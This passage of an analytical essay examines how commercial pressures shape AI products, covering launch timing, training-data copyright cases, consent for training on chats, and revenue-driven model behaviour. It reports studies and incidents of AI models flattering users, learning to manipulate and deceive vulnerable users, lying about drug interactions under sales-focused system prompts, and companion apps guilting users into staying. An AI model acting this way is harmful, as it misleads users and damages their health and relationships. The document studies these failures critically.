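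Later work on informal deadlines, such as the end of the year, gives Carpenter some support. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that about 20% of approvals come in a December surge, and that those drugs have more adverse outcomes. The timing of the holiday doesn't depend on a drug's risk, so this pattern is harder to explain by risky drugs taking longer to review, though reviewers may still choose which files to finish before the holiday. A recent review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, describes the evidence on formal deadlines as suggesting a "potential link", which seems about right.

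The comparison with AI is loose. FDA officials don't earn anything from the drugs they approve, while an AI company profits from its launches and can choose its own deadline. It can also change a model after release, but a drug can't be changed once a patient has taken it. The proposed mechanism should still worry AI developers, because they also leave the warnings and final safeguards until late, and these probably suffer when a launch date is too early.

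### Which timing choices change the risk

Some release dates hardly matter to anyone outside the company. A developer might hold a finished model for a week to announce it at a conference, or delay the Danish version because the menus are still in English. The only effect on other people is a short wait for users, so the company can decide on commercial grounds. The same is true if it brings a launch forward because the tests have finished early and everyone agrees the model passed.

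Other scheduling choices look just as routine but change the risk. If managers announce a launch date before the tests have finished, they make it harder to respond to a bad result, because a delay will publicly disappoint customers and investors. They could avoid some of this by announcing only the month, or by waiting for the results before they announce a date.

The timing decisions that affect outsiders most may come before a company chooses a launch date. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, so a later release wouldn't have protected it. Testing them later, once OpenAI had better monitoring in place, might have helped. Anthropic's decision in November to put off a training run also addressed timing before release.

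A long delay can add to the danger if nobody uses the time well. A finished model that sits on the company's servers for six months can still be stolen, and researchers may be using it to build a stronger one. The testers may also have moved on to another project. If managers say they are delaying for safety, it's fair to ask who is working on what, and which result would let them launch.

When a company wants to bring a launch forward, it can also ask what the remaining time is for. Suppose a rival's announcement leads a product manager to ask for a launch ten days earlier. If those days were set aside for a promotional video, she can have the earlier date. If they were set aside for outside testing, she should have to explain to someone who can refuse why the hospital will be just as safe without that testing.

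## Training data: whose rights and which risks a data choice affects

Managers can change a launch date until the day of the launch, but they choose the training data long before then. That choice can affect people who never use the model, such as a novelist whose book the developer copied.

Developers have good reasons to treat data as an ordinary business input, because it is expensive and gives them a competitive advantage. Anthropic spent many millions of dollars on print books, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025), and Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) cites a report that valued OpenAI's content deal with News Corp at more than $250 million. Anthropic's engineers also compared training on more books, fewer books and different books. A rival that learned which mixture worked best could skip those experiments,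 so developers guard their mixtures as trade secrets.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose how OpenAI built the dataset, how large the model is or how it was trained, and cites both competition and safety as reasons. Since both reasons favoured withholding the information, it's hard to tell how much safety mattered.

### Copying books

Three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books without permission. According to the court order, the company downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. Judge William Alsup wrote that Anthropic could have bought books from many places but preferred to avoid what Amodei called a "legal/practice/business slog". The downloading was also partly habit, as Lee (2025) explains in *The first copyright ruling on generative AI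 training is a win*, because AI researchers had traditionally downloaded data without worrying about copyright when few models had much commercial value.

Anthropic later became less keen on training with pirated books, for legal reasons, but it kept the copies it had. In 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He wrote to major publishers about licences but let the conversations lapse. His team instead bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand. Contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper.

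Anthropic's defence was fair use, a rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. In June 2025 Alsup applied this test separately to each way Anthropic had used the books:

- Training models on them was fair use, because the models learned to produce new text and nobody alleged that Claude had given users infringing copies.
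- Scanning the purchased books was fair use, because each scan replaced a paper copy that Anthropic already owned.
- Keeping a permanent library of pirated books was not fair use. Anthropic kept even those it had decided never to train on, and Alsup saw no justification "except for Anthropic's pocketbook and convenience".

Anthropic had commercial motives for all of this, and some titles were in both the pirated and the purchased collections. Alsup reached different conclusions because he looked at what the company did with each copy and whether it had any right to that copy, so saving money was a good reason to buy used books but didn't excuse pirating them.

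His account of the piracy needs some caution because at that stage of the case he had to accept the authors' version of the facts about the pirated copies, and Anthropic settled before a jury could hear the evidence.

A judge approved the settlement in July 2026. Anthropic pays $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of them, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files. Some authors objected that the payment was too small or that the deal wrongly left people out, but the judge overruled them, as The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports. Some who had opted out are still suing.

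At a hypothetical price of $20 each, Anthropic could have bought all 482,000 books for less than $10 million. The settlement cost about 150 times as much. A manager who cared only about profit should therefore have bought the books, but she would have known this only if she expected to be caught. Downloading the library would have been just as wrong if nobody had discovered it, but it would have been cheaper than buying the books.

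### Whether authors are owed more than the price of a book

Buying the books removes the wrong that Alsup found, but it may do little for their authors. When Anthropic buys a second-hand novel, the novelist gets none of the money. She may also mind the training much more than the loss of one sale, because the model can help other people write novels that compete with hers.

Alsup thought the complaint about competition from AI work was no different from objecting that schools teach children to write well. He held that copyright law doesn't protect authors from competition. The Authors Guild's *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case* replied that he had ignored the harm to authors when AI work saturates their market.

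A model's learning from books differs from a schoolchild's more in scale than in principle. A child who learns from a novelist's books may write a few of her own twenty years later, while a model can produce thousands of stories in an afternoon. But if losing readers to a cheaper competitor doesn't wrong an author, it isn't obvious why losing them faster would. On Heath's approach, the novelist is in much the same position as a translator whose work a model does for less. She has a stronger complaint if the developer owed her something for using her book.

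American judges disagree about whether it does. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, because the authors hadn't produced evidence of harm to their market. But he warned that training "in many circumstances" would not be fair use, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, music publishers square off on ‘fair use’ defence*.

In September 2026 the Third Circuit, the first appeal court to consider AI training, held that ROSS Intelligence's copying was not fair use. ROSS wanted to build a legal search tool to compete with Westlaw, a research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026) explains that Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, so ROSS trained the tool on memos based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. ROSS could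 have used the court opinions themselves, which were free, but found the headnotes easier. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote, in a passage quoted by the National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*.

That sentence resembles Alsup's remark about convenience, but the decision may not help novelists much. ROSS's tool was a direct substitute for Westlaw, and the court distinguished it from generative AI because it couldn't write new text.

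The courts also differ on whether an unpaid licence fee counts as harm. The Third Circuit thought it did, because a market for licensing headnotes as training data was developing. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) contrasts this with the two California rulings. Alsup held that copyright doesn't entitle authors to a market for licensing their work as training data, and Chhabria thought that counting the lost fees would be circular when the use was transformative. An author loses a fee only if the developer was required to pay one, so the loss can't be used to show that payment was required.

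The same circularity makes it hard to settle the ethical question with economics, because an economist can't say whether the market has failed authors until someone decides what authors are entitled to. Unpaid training imposes a cost on the novelist if she has a right to charge for it. Otherwise, the developer has simply learned from a book it bought.

Anthropic argued that even if authors could charge, the cost of making so many deals would exceed what it expected to gain. Alsup thought the evidence could support either side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a book is worth $50 to the developer, its author would accept $20, and finding her and negotiating costs $200. They won't make a deal, although both would have liked one. If a collecting society negotiates for thousands of authors, the cost might fall to $5 a book, and everyone can gain. High negotiating costs are therefore a reason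 to organise licensing better, but only weak evidence that authors don't mind. Sher Tremonte adds that licences may cost more than a start-up can afford. A strict rule could leave the largest developers with fewer rivals.

Several cases could still change the law. In October 2026 Anthropic asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that training on song lyrics is fair use, and she didn't decide at the hearing. The publishers in that case allege that Claude, when asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, returned the words to "American Pie" (Music Business Worldwide, *Music publishers file amended lyrics lawsuit against Anthropic*, 2026). Alsup had said that a case involving infringing output would be different from the one before him. In a second suit, over more than 20,000 songs, a judge dismissed the publishers' claims on November 4 but let them try again (Atkins, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric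 Infringement Claims, For Now*, 2026). The combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

Courts elsewhere are only beginning to consider such claims. According to Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026), the Delhi High Court held in July that it could hear a news agency's claim against OpenAI even though the company's servers are abroad, but it refused interim relief.

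Anthropic's lawyer told reporters that Alsup's ruling on training "remains the law today". That overstates the reach of one trial judge's decision, which other courts needn't follow. A developer that relies on it takes a reasonable legal risk, but a novelist whose book was used for training shares that risk, since she may wait years to be paid if the ruling proves wrong.

Payment can remove most of the harm from copying, because the loss is mostly financial. Consent matters more to an author who wouldn't want her work in a model at any price. A developer that has lawfully bought or licensed its books can still make many commercial choices without wronging anyone, such as preferring cookery to crime fiction or paying more for well-edited prose.

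### Training on users' chats

A novelist at least meant other people to read her book, but someone who asks a chatbot about a lump in his neck may not want anyone else to see the conversation, let alone train a model on it.

In August 2025 Anthropic changed its terms for free, Pro and Max users. *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the change as letting users choose whether the company trains on their chats and coding sessions. Users who agreed would help it improve Claude's skills and detect scams and abuse. Anthropic would keep their data for up to five years, compared with 30 days for those who declined. The change covered only new chats and old ones that a user resumed, and Anthropic said it would exclude deleted conversations. Existing users had until October 8 to decide, and after that they had to choose a setting to keep using Claude.

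Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, explains that Anthropic had previously trained on chats only if users turned the setting on, but the new terms allowed it to do so unless they turned it off. The form's design also favoured sharing. ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* (2025) describes a prominent "Accept" button and a smaller switch for training, which Anthropic had already set to "On".

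The starting position of a data-sharing switch can matter more than anything in the policy. Suppose that of a million users, 100,000 would deliberately choose to share, 200,000 would refuse, and 700,000 would leave the switch as they found it. The company would get chats from 100,000 people if the switch started at "Off" and from 800,000 if it started at "On". Most of the extra chats would come from people who never thought about the question, so their leaving the switch on is weak evidence that they wanted to share.

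In February 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, published *AI (and other) Companies* (2024), a post warning against quiet changes to terms of service. It described a conflict between companies' "powerful business incentives" to use customers' data for AI and the privacy promises they had already made (quoted in Weiner, *FTC warns companies “quiet changing” their TOS because of AI*, 2024). The agency said it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using people's data for training and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment". Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024) notes that the agency cited a case from two decades earlier against Gateway Learning, which had changed its privacy policy so it could share customers' information without telling them or getting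 their consent.

Anthropic's change seems to avoid the main fault the FTC described. The company announced it, showed existing users a notice and didn't train on old chats unless someone reopened them. But a company can avoid deceiving people and still get their agreement too easily. A tired user who clicks the large button to get back to work has technically agreed, and he may not realise that resuming last year's conversation about his divorce makes it available for training.

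Anthropic's change didn't apply to companies, schools and governments on its commercial terms, or to developers who connect to Claude through its programming interface. A bank can refuse to buy unless its data is kept confidential, while a person with a free account has little to bargain with. Treating them differently may make commercial sense, but privacy matters at least as much to the person asking about his neck as to the bank.

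Better consent would remove much of this problem. Anthropic could leave the training setting off by default, or make users pick "yes" or "no" without suggesting an answer. It could also offer a discount, although the people who most need the money would be the most likely to accept. But a user can't consent for everyone he mentions. If he describes his sister's breakdown to ask how he can help her, she can't opt out. Anthropic says it filters or obscures sensitive data, which would help her more than any choice the company gives her brother.

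Users can change their minds later, but ICAI notes that this affects only future chats and that Anthropic can't withdraw data it has already used. Because of this separability problem, the company needs good consent before it collects the data. If it gets that consent and protects the people users mention, it can decide for commercial reasons whether to train on the chats.

### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

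A developer owes something to the people whose work it copies or whose personal data it uses. It also has to think about text that nobody minds it using, such as a published paper on how a virus spreads, because the finished model might help someone misuse the paper's findings.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested whether developers can prevent this by removing such text before training. The study concerned models with open weights, which anyone can download and alter. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the weights can train it further on dangerous text until it stops refusing. Earlier safeguards often failed within a few dozen steps of this extra training. The researchers wanted a model with little dangerous knowledge to recover.

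The researchers first ran a quick search to flag documents containing terms linked to biological threats, then used a trained classifier to select which of those to remove. This let them keep many harmless texts that merely mentioned a virus. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training required. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, and compared those trained on the filtered data with those trained on all of it.

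The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for knowledge about biological weapons, and the researchers found no loss in unrelated abilities. The models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as existing safeguards could.

The result makes it harder for a developer to say that safer data would ruin its product. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found by a search tool, so a filter protects less if the developer also gives the model access to the web. The models were also small by the standards of leading developers, and a more capable one might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it had kept. Proxy questions also can't show exactly how much a model would help someone in a laboratory.

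Removing dangerous material from training data would work better for some dangers than for others. A developer can remove papers on enhancing a virus and keep most of what doctors need. Removing what an intruder needs to break into a hospital's network would be much harder, because the hospital's security staff need to know nearly the same things.

Legitimate users may lose the most. A vaccine researcher could find that the model has little information about the virus she studies, even though its average score on general tests hasn't changed. The developer might offer her a separate model that includes the missing information, hosted on the developer's own servers and available only to researchers it has vetted. That would be more expensive than selling one model to everyone, but laboratories' fees could cover the extra cost.

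Neither consent nor payment deals with the risk to the public. A developer can't ask everyone who might die in an epidemic whether they accept that risk in exchange for a slightly better biology model, and compensation wouldn't help those who died. The developer should therefore decide how much protection it needs before it compares prices. If two filters work equally well, it can buy the cheaper one. It can ignore the risk to the public when choosing between two collections of recipes.

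### Telling outsiders what the data contains

A vaccine researcher who gets a poor answer can't easily tell whether the developer removed the relevant papers or the model learned them badly. Similarly, the novelist can't ask for payment if she doesn't know that a developer copied her book.

Companies have become less open about this, judging by an annual index that scores developers out of 100 for transparency. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025) reports that the average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about, along with computing power and what happens after a model's release. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added questions about how companies acquire data and covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The average also covers many subjects, so the score for data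 alone is probably lower.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template from the European Commission. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 is an example.

California has a similar law, the Training Data Transparency Act, which took effect in January 2026. PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) describes it as part of a first wave of AI regulation that focused on what goes into models. Developers must post a general description of their datasets, including where the data came from, whether they bought or licensed it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material.

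These summaries help a legislator or a journalist more than the novelist, who may learn that a model was trained on many books but not whether hers was among them. The authors in the *Bartz* case learned much of what they knew by suing, which few authors can afford. Even then, Anthropic took back a spreadsheet it had handed over, which showed the mixtures of data it had used to train various models, and the two sides were still arguing about it when Alsup ruled.

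Developers do lose some competitive advantage by disclosing more. If a company publishes exactly how much poetry, computer code and medical writing it used, its rivals get the results of expensive experiments for free. But the novelist doesn't need to know those amounts. The company could let her search for her own title and get a yes or no, or show its full records to an auditor who keeps them confidential. Either would give away much less than publishing everything, though a rival might learn a little by searching for thousands of titles.

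The safety reason OpenAI gave in 2023 for keeping details of its training data secret is sometimes a good one. A list of every document a filter removed for being too dangerous would help someone who wanted to build a weapon find useful material. That is a reason to withhold the list, but not to hide whether the company bought its novels or took them from a pirate site. A developer that uses safety to justify secrecy should be able to explain what harm disclosing each item could do.

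Payment is a poor substitute for disclosure, since people can't agree on a price for a use they don't know about. Once outsiders can find out what affects them, competition is reason enough for the company to keep the rest of its data mix secret, including the proportions of poetry and computer code.

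## How revenue and engagement goals change what a product does

After choosing the data, a developer has to decide what the model should be like to talk to. The developer needs a measure of which answers are good, both for post-training and for trials before an update, in which it tests several versions on small groups of users and keeps the one that does best. Experts can judge whether an answer is correct and wise, but they are slow and expensive. Thumbs-up clicks, return visits and sales are cheap to count and help the company predict its revenue.

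### How a measure selects behaviour

Approval is usually a reasonable measure because people tend to like answers that help them, but they also like some that don't. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should leave her job to sell candles, and her plan isn't financially sound. An honest answer points this out, while a flattering one praises her courage. Say the honest answer scores 9 out of 10 for accuracy and 6 for approval, and the flattering one scores 5 and 9. The developer combines the two scores, and training makes the model more likely to give the answer with the higher total.

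| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.50 | 7.00 |
| 55% | 7.35 | 7.20 |
| 60% | 7.20 | 7.40 |

Suppose user approval starts with half the weight in scoring a model's answers. One team makes a change that raises that weight by five points, and finds that the honest answer still scores higher than the flattering one. A second team, starting from the same weight, makes a different change that also adds five points, and finds nothing wrong. When the company combines the two changes, the flattering answer scores higher, although nobody wanted this and both teams tested their work properly. Researchers call the result sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests.

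User trials select behaviour in the same way. One version of a chatbot may get more return visits because it solves people's problems, and another because it ends every answer with a teasing question, but the company can't tell the two apart by counting visits.

An average can also hide harm to a small group of users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to this, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. If 2% of the real people in a 10,000-person trial were vulnerable, a model like that would mistreat 200 people. If those 200 also clicked thumbs-up, the company would see only satisfied users.

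### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

Something similar to the candle example happened to ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind the chatbot. The updated model began to flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains the causes in unusual detail.

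OpenAI already combined several reward signals in training, including whether answers were correct, safe and liked by users. The update added another, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

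OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch thought its behaviour felt "slightly off". None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

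By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach a great many people.

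OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before launches, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the trial results looked good. These promises are better evidence of what OpenAI thought had gone wrong than of how it behaved later.

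Before the update, the OpenAI safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a weapon. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it reviewed general behaviour less formally. So when testers disliked the model's manner, their objection looked like a matter of product quality, and the trial seemed to show that customers were happy with the product. OpenAI had in effect treated the model's personality as separate from safety and checked it less strictly, and the harm came from that personality.

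Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions revenue, and there is no need to assume anyone chose flattery to make money. The staff may have sincerely believed that if users liked a version, it was better for them. This was a reasonable guess, but the staff had a warning that it might be wrong and no test that could settle it.

### Why people prefer the flattering answer

The users in OpenAI's trial were probably typical. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models approved of what a user had done or planned to do 49% more often, on average, than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They selected only posts where the forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong, and the models sided with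 the writer in 51% of them.

A forum's verdict isn't always right, since its members hear only one side of the quarrel. But that side comes from the person who wants to look good, so if the members still blame him and the model, given the same account, does not, the model is more easily swayed than they are.

In the most realistic of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. About half got a sycophantic version. Afterwards, they were about 25% more convinced than the others that they had been right, and about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two experiments with imaginary conflicts. Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions after one conversation, so we don't know how many apologies the flattery prevented.

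In the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the sycophantic model's answers about 9% higher in quality than the non-sycophantic model's. They also trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, even though it made them worse at settling their quarrels. A product manager who compared the two versions in a trial would therefore pick the sycophantic one.

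A company has good reason to let users ask for encouragement rather than overrule them. Lecturing a man who wants support after an argument seems patronising, and a friend would often take his side too. This reason is weaker when users think they are getting an impartial opinion. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants rated flattering and non-flattering AIs as equally objective. The flattery was often hard to spot because it came in neutral, academic language. When a user said he had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, one model replied that his actions seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

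The girlfriend isn't part of the conversation, but if the chatbot makes her boyfriend less likely to apologise, she is harmed too. So even if he would happily choose the flattering version knowing full well what it does, his choice doesn't settle whether the company should offer it.

### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

Clicks on a thumbs-up button are tied to revenue only fairly indirectly. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train models directly for success in a market. Two small open models, from the Qwen and Llama families, wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each task used 1,024 real product descriptions, biographies or articles for training and another 1,024 for testing.

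A model wrote two messages about the same item, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, said which they preferred and why. The researchers trained the model to produce messages like the winning one, and in a second method they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought. They then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

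In most cases, the trained versions won more often than the originals, but harmful content also rose in 18 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm. Qwen's social media posts fit the paper's title best. With the second method, they won about 57.5% of contests against the original model, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. One post raised the death toll in a bombing from the reported 78 to 80. Training had favoured whatever held the audience's attention, though nobody had asked for a higher number.

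The increases are smaller in practice than they sound as percentages. Llama's rate of misrepresenting products rose by 14%, but only from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%, or about three more in every thousand. A large shop using the model could still mislead many customers.

The link between winning and deceiving was also weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but according to the paper's tables, the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. Training Qwen to sell increased its misrepresentations by 40% to 57% but hardly improved its sales. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. When El and Zou described the simulated audience by demographics such as age and income instead of by biography, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose, but on average election disinformation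 didn't change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

So a developer that trains a model for sales has to check whether the model has become deceptive. The simulated audience also couldn't look up whether a product was really made of silicone, as the model had claimed, while real customers could and might return it. But when El and Zou showed people pairs of Llama's product descriptions, participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, almost exactly the advantage that the simulation had predicted. This suggests that people don't check a sales pitch much before they buy.

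### Sales instructions from a business customer

Commercial goals can also enter after training. A shop that uses a model to serve its customers writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that customers don't see. In *The Missing Red Line*, Petrova and Burden (2026) studied what happens when those instructions conflict with a customer's safety.

The researchers wrote 32 scenarios in healthcare, finance, law, travel and shopping. In each, the products with the highest profit margins were also the most likely to harm the user. They ran every scenario with five system prompts, ranging from a neutral prompt to one that made revenue the only measure of success and forbade warnings that might discourage a buyer. One AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played a customer who pressed the assistant over several turns, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, scored the assistant's conduct from 1 to 10, where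 7 or more counted as a catastrophic failure.

Under the most extreme prompt, six of the eight models failed catastrophically in 17% to 41% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in 2%, and Claude Opus 4.5 in none. Grok 4.1, which had the highest rate, told a user on blood thinners that a supplement had no known interactions. Gemini 3 Pro told a diabetic that a high-sugar supplement was "perfectly safe for your condition". The models were no more careful when the possible harm was more severe, and five did significantly worse.

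The only model with a perfect record was also the judge, which looks suspicious. To check for bias, Petrova and Burden had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score 450 related conversations, and both also rated the Claude models higher than the rest, by a similar margin. People who scored 100 conversations largely agreed with the judge. These checks don't cover the simulated customer, which was also a Claude model and may have been worse at finding pressure that works on other Claude models.

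Not all the failures came from commercial pressure. Under the neutral prompt, which told the assistant to put safety first, Mistral Large helped a 19-year-old plan to deceive her parents about a trip to Syria. The paper is also short, and some of its figures conflict, with over 350 catastrophic conversations mentioned in one place and 500 in another. Companies had replaced several of these models by the end of 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to the newest products.

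The difference between the models is more informative than the rates, because two developers' models almost always refused to put a sale before the user's health. This undermines the excuse that a useful commercial assistant must obey the shop. A developer can let shops decide which products the assistant recommends and what tone it uses, without letting them decide whether it lies about drug interactions. This applies the argument from permissible options to a prompt. This approach only works if the developer has decided where the limit lies and trained the model to keep to it.

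### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

Companies that make companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner, mainly want users to stay. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six popular apps respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user and say goodbye after four exchanges, then recorded the app's reply. They did this 200 times for each app.

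In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. They suggested that the user was leaving too soon, hinted at something exciting still to come, or pleaded loneliness. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, had none. It is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and the only one of the six that sold no premium extras. Because Flourish was the only app of its kind, we can't tell whether its legal form, purpose or way of making money explains the difference.

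The audit also can't show that anyone designed the replies to keep people talking. Some of these apps let users create characters, and a model can pick up clinging behaviour from romantic fiction. But a company that reads its own conversations can discover this behaviour, and has little reason to stop it if the company measures success by time spent in the app.

The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 people read a goodbye and a reply, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to give up the app. The table gives the averages.

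| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to give up the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let go | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

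All the manipulative replies kept people longer, with no sign that they stayed because they were enjoying themselves. Among those who wrote back and whose conversations the researchers read, three quarters repeated that they wanted to go. Many wrote back just to be polite. People lost only a minute or so, and they were paid volunteers talking to a stranger, so the experiment is weak evidence about someone who has confided in the same companion every night for a year.

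The begging and grabbing tactics made people want to give up the app, so a company that used them might lose customers. Hinting at one more thing to say worked best and didn't significantly affect people's wish to give up the app, even though they recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. A company that tried all five tactics and tracked both usage and cancellations would learn to use the hint.

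### Advertising in chatbots

The way a company charges affects how much it wants people to use its product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an hour of chat costs a company 10 cents in computing. A subscriber who pays $20 a month brings in $19 after computing costs if he chats for ten hours that month, and $10 if he chats for a hundred. The company wants him to renew but would prefer that he chat less. If he pays nothing and the company earns 30 cents an hour from advertisements, he brings in $2 after computing costs for ten hours and $20 for a hundred.

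De Freitas and colleagues found advertisements in the companion apps PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai, which had the highest, second-highest and lowest rates of manipulation among the five apps. Three apps are far too few to show whether advertising affects manipulation, and these three don't suggest a simple relationship.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT for users in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said that advertisers wouldn't influence answers or see people's conversations, and that it would label the ads and keep them separate from the answers. It also said it wouldn't show ads to users it believed to be under 18, or next to sensitive subjects such as health and politics. The next month, Anthropic announced that it would keep Claude free of ads.

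These safeguards address the most obvious danger, that a chatbot will recommend a mattress because the manufacturer paid for it. They also keep advertisements away from some of the people most likely to be hurt by them. They do less about the incentive to keep people talking, because a company can label every advertisement and still profit from a chatbot that prolongs conversations. OpenAI has said that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Outsiders can see whether an advertisement is labelled, but they can't see which measure the company used to choose between two versions of a model.

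A chatbot without advertisements isn't necessarily safer, because flattery can persuade subscribers to renew and free users to stay. ChatGPT had no advertisements in April 2025, when OpenAI released the update that made it sycophantic.

### Lawsuits over harm to young users

Young people may be especially likely to trust a chatbot that agrees with them, and almost a third of American teenagers report having serious conversations with AI instead of other people, according to Stanford. Several families have sued AI companies after a child's death, claiming the product's design was partly to blame.

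In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.ai, one of the apps in the study of goodbyes, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that its chatbots had drawn him into an intense emotional relationship and that the company had failed to protect children. In January 2026 the company and Google, which she had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others before a court had decided whether the allegations were true.

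Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI designed it to make users dependent. They also cite the company's shortened safety tests of GPT-4o. In November, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

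If both sides' factual claims are right, the model gave a vulnerable boy good advice many times but also gave him harmful replies. A test that counted how often it recommended a helpline could give it a high score. To find the fault, someone would have to read long conversations in full, which takes much more time than counting clicks.

Lawsuits, like fines for cutting tests, can give a company a financial reason to do this work. But they come years after the design decisions, and it is hard to prove what part a chatbot played in a death. Families who never see the conversations may not know they have a case.

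### When customers correct the problem and when they reward it

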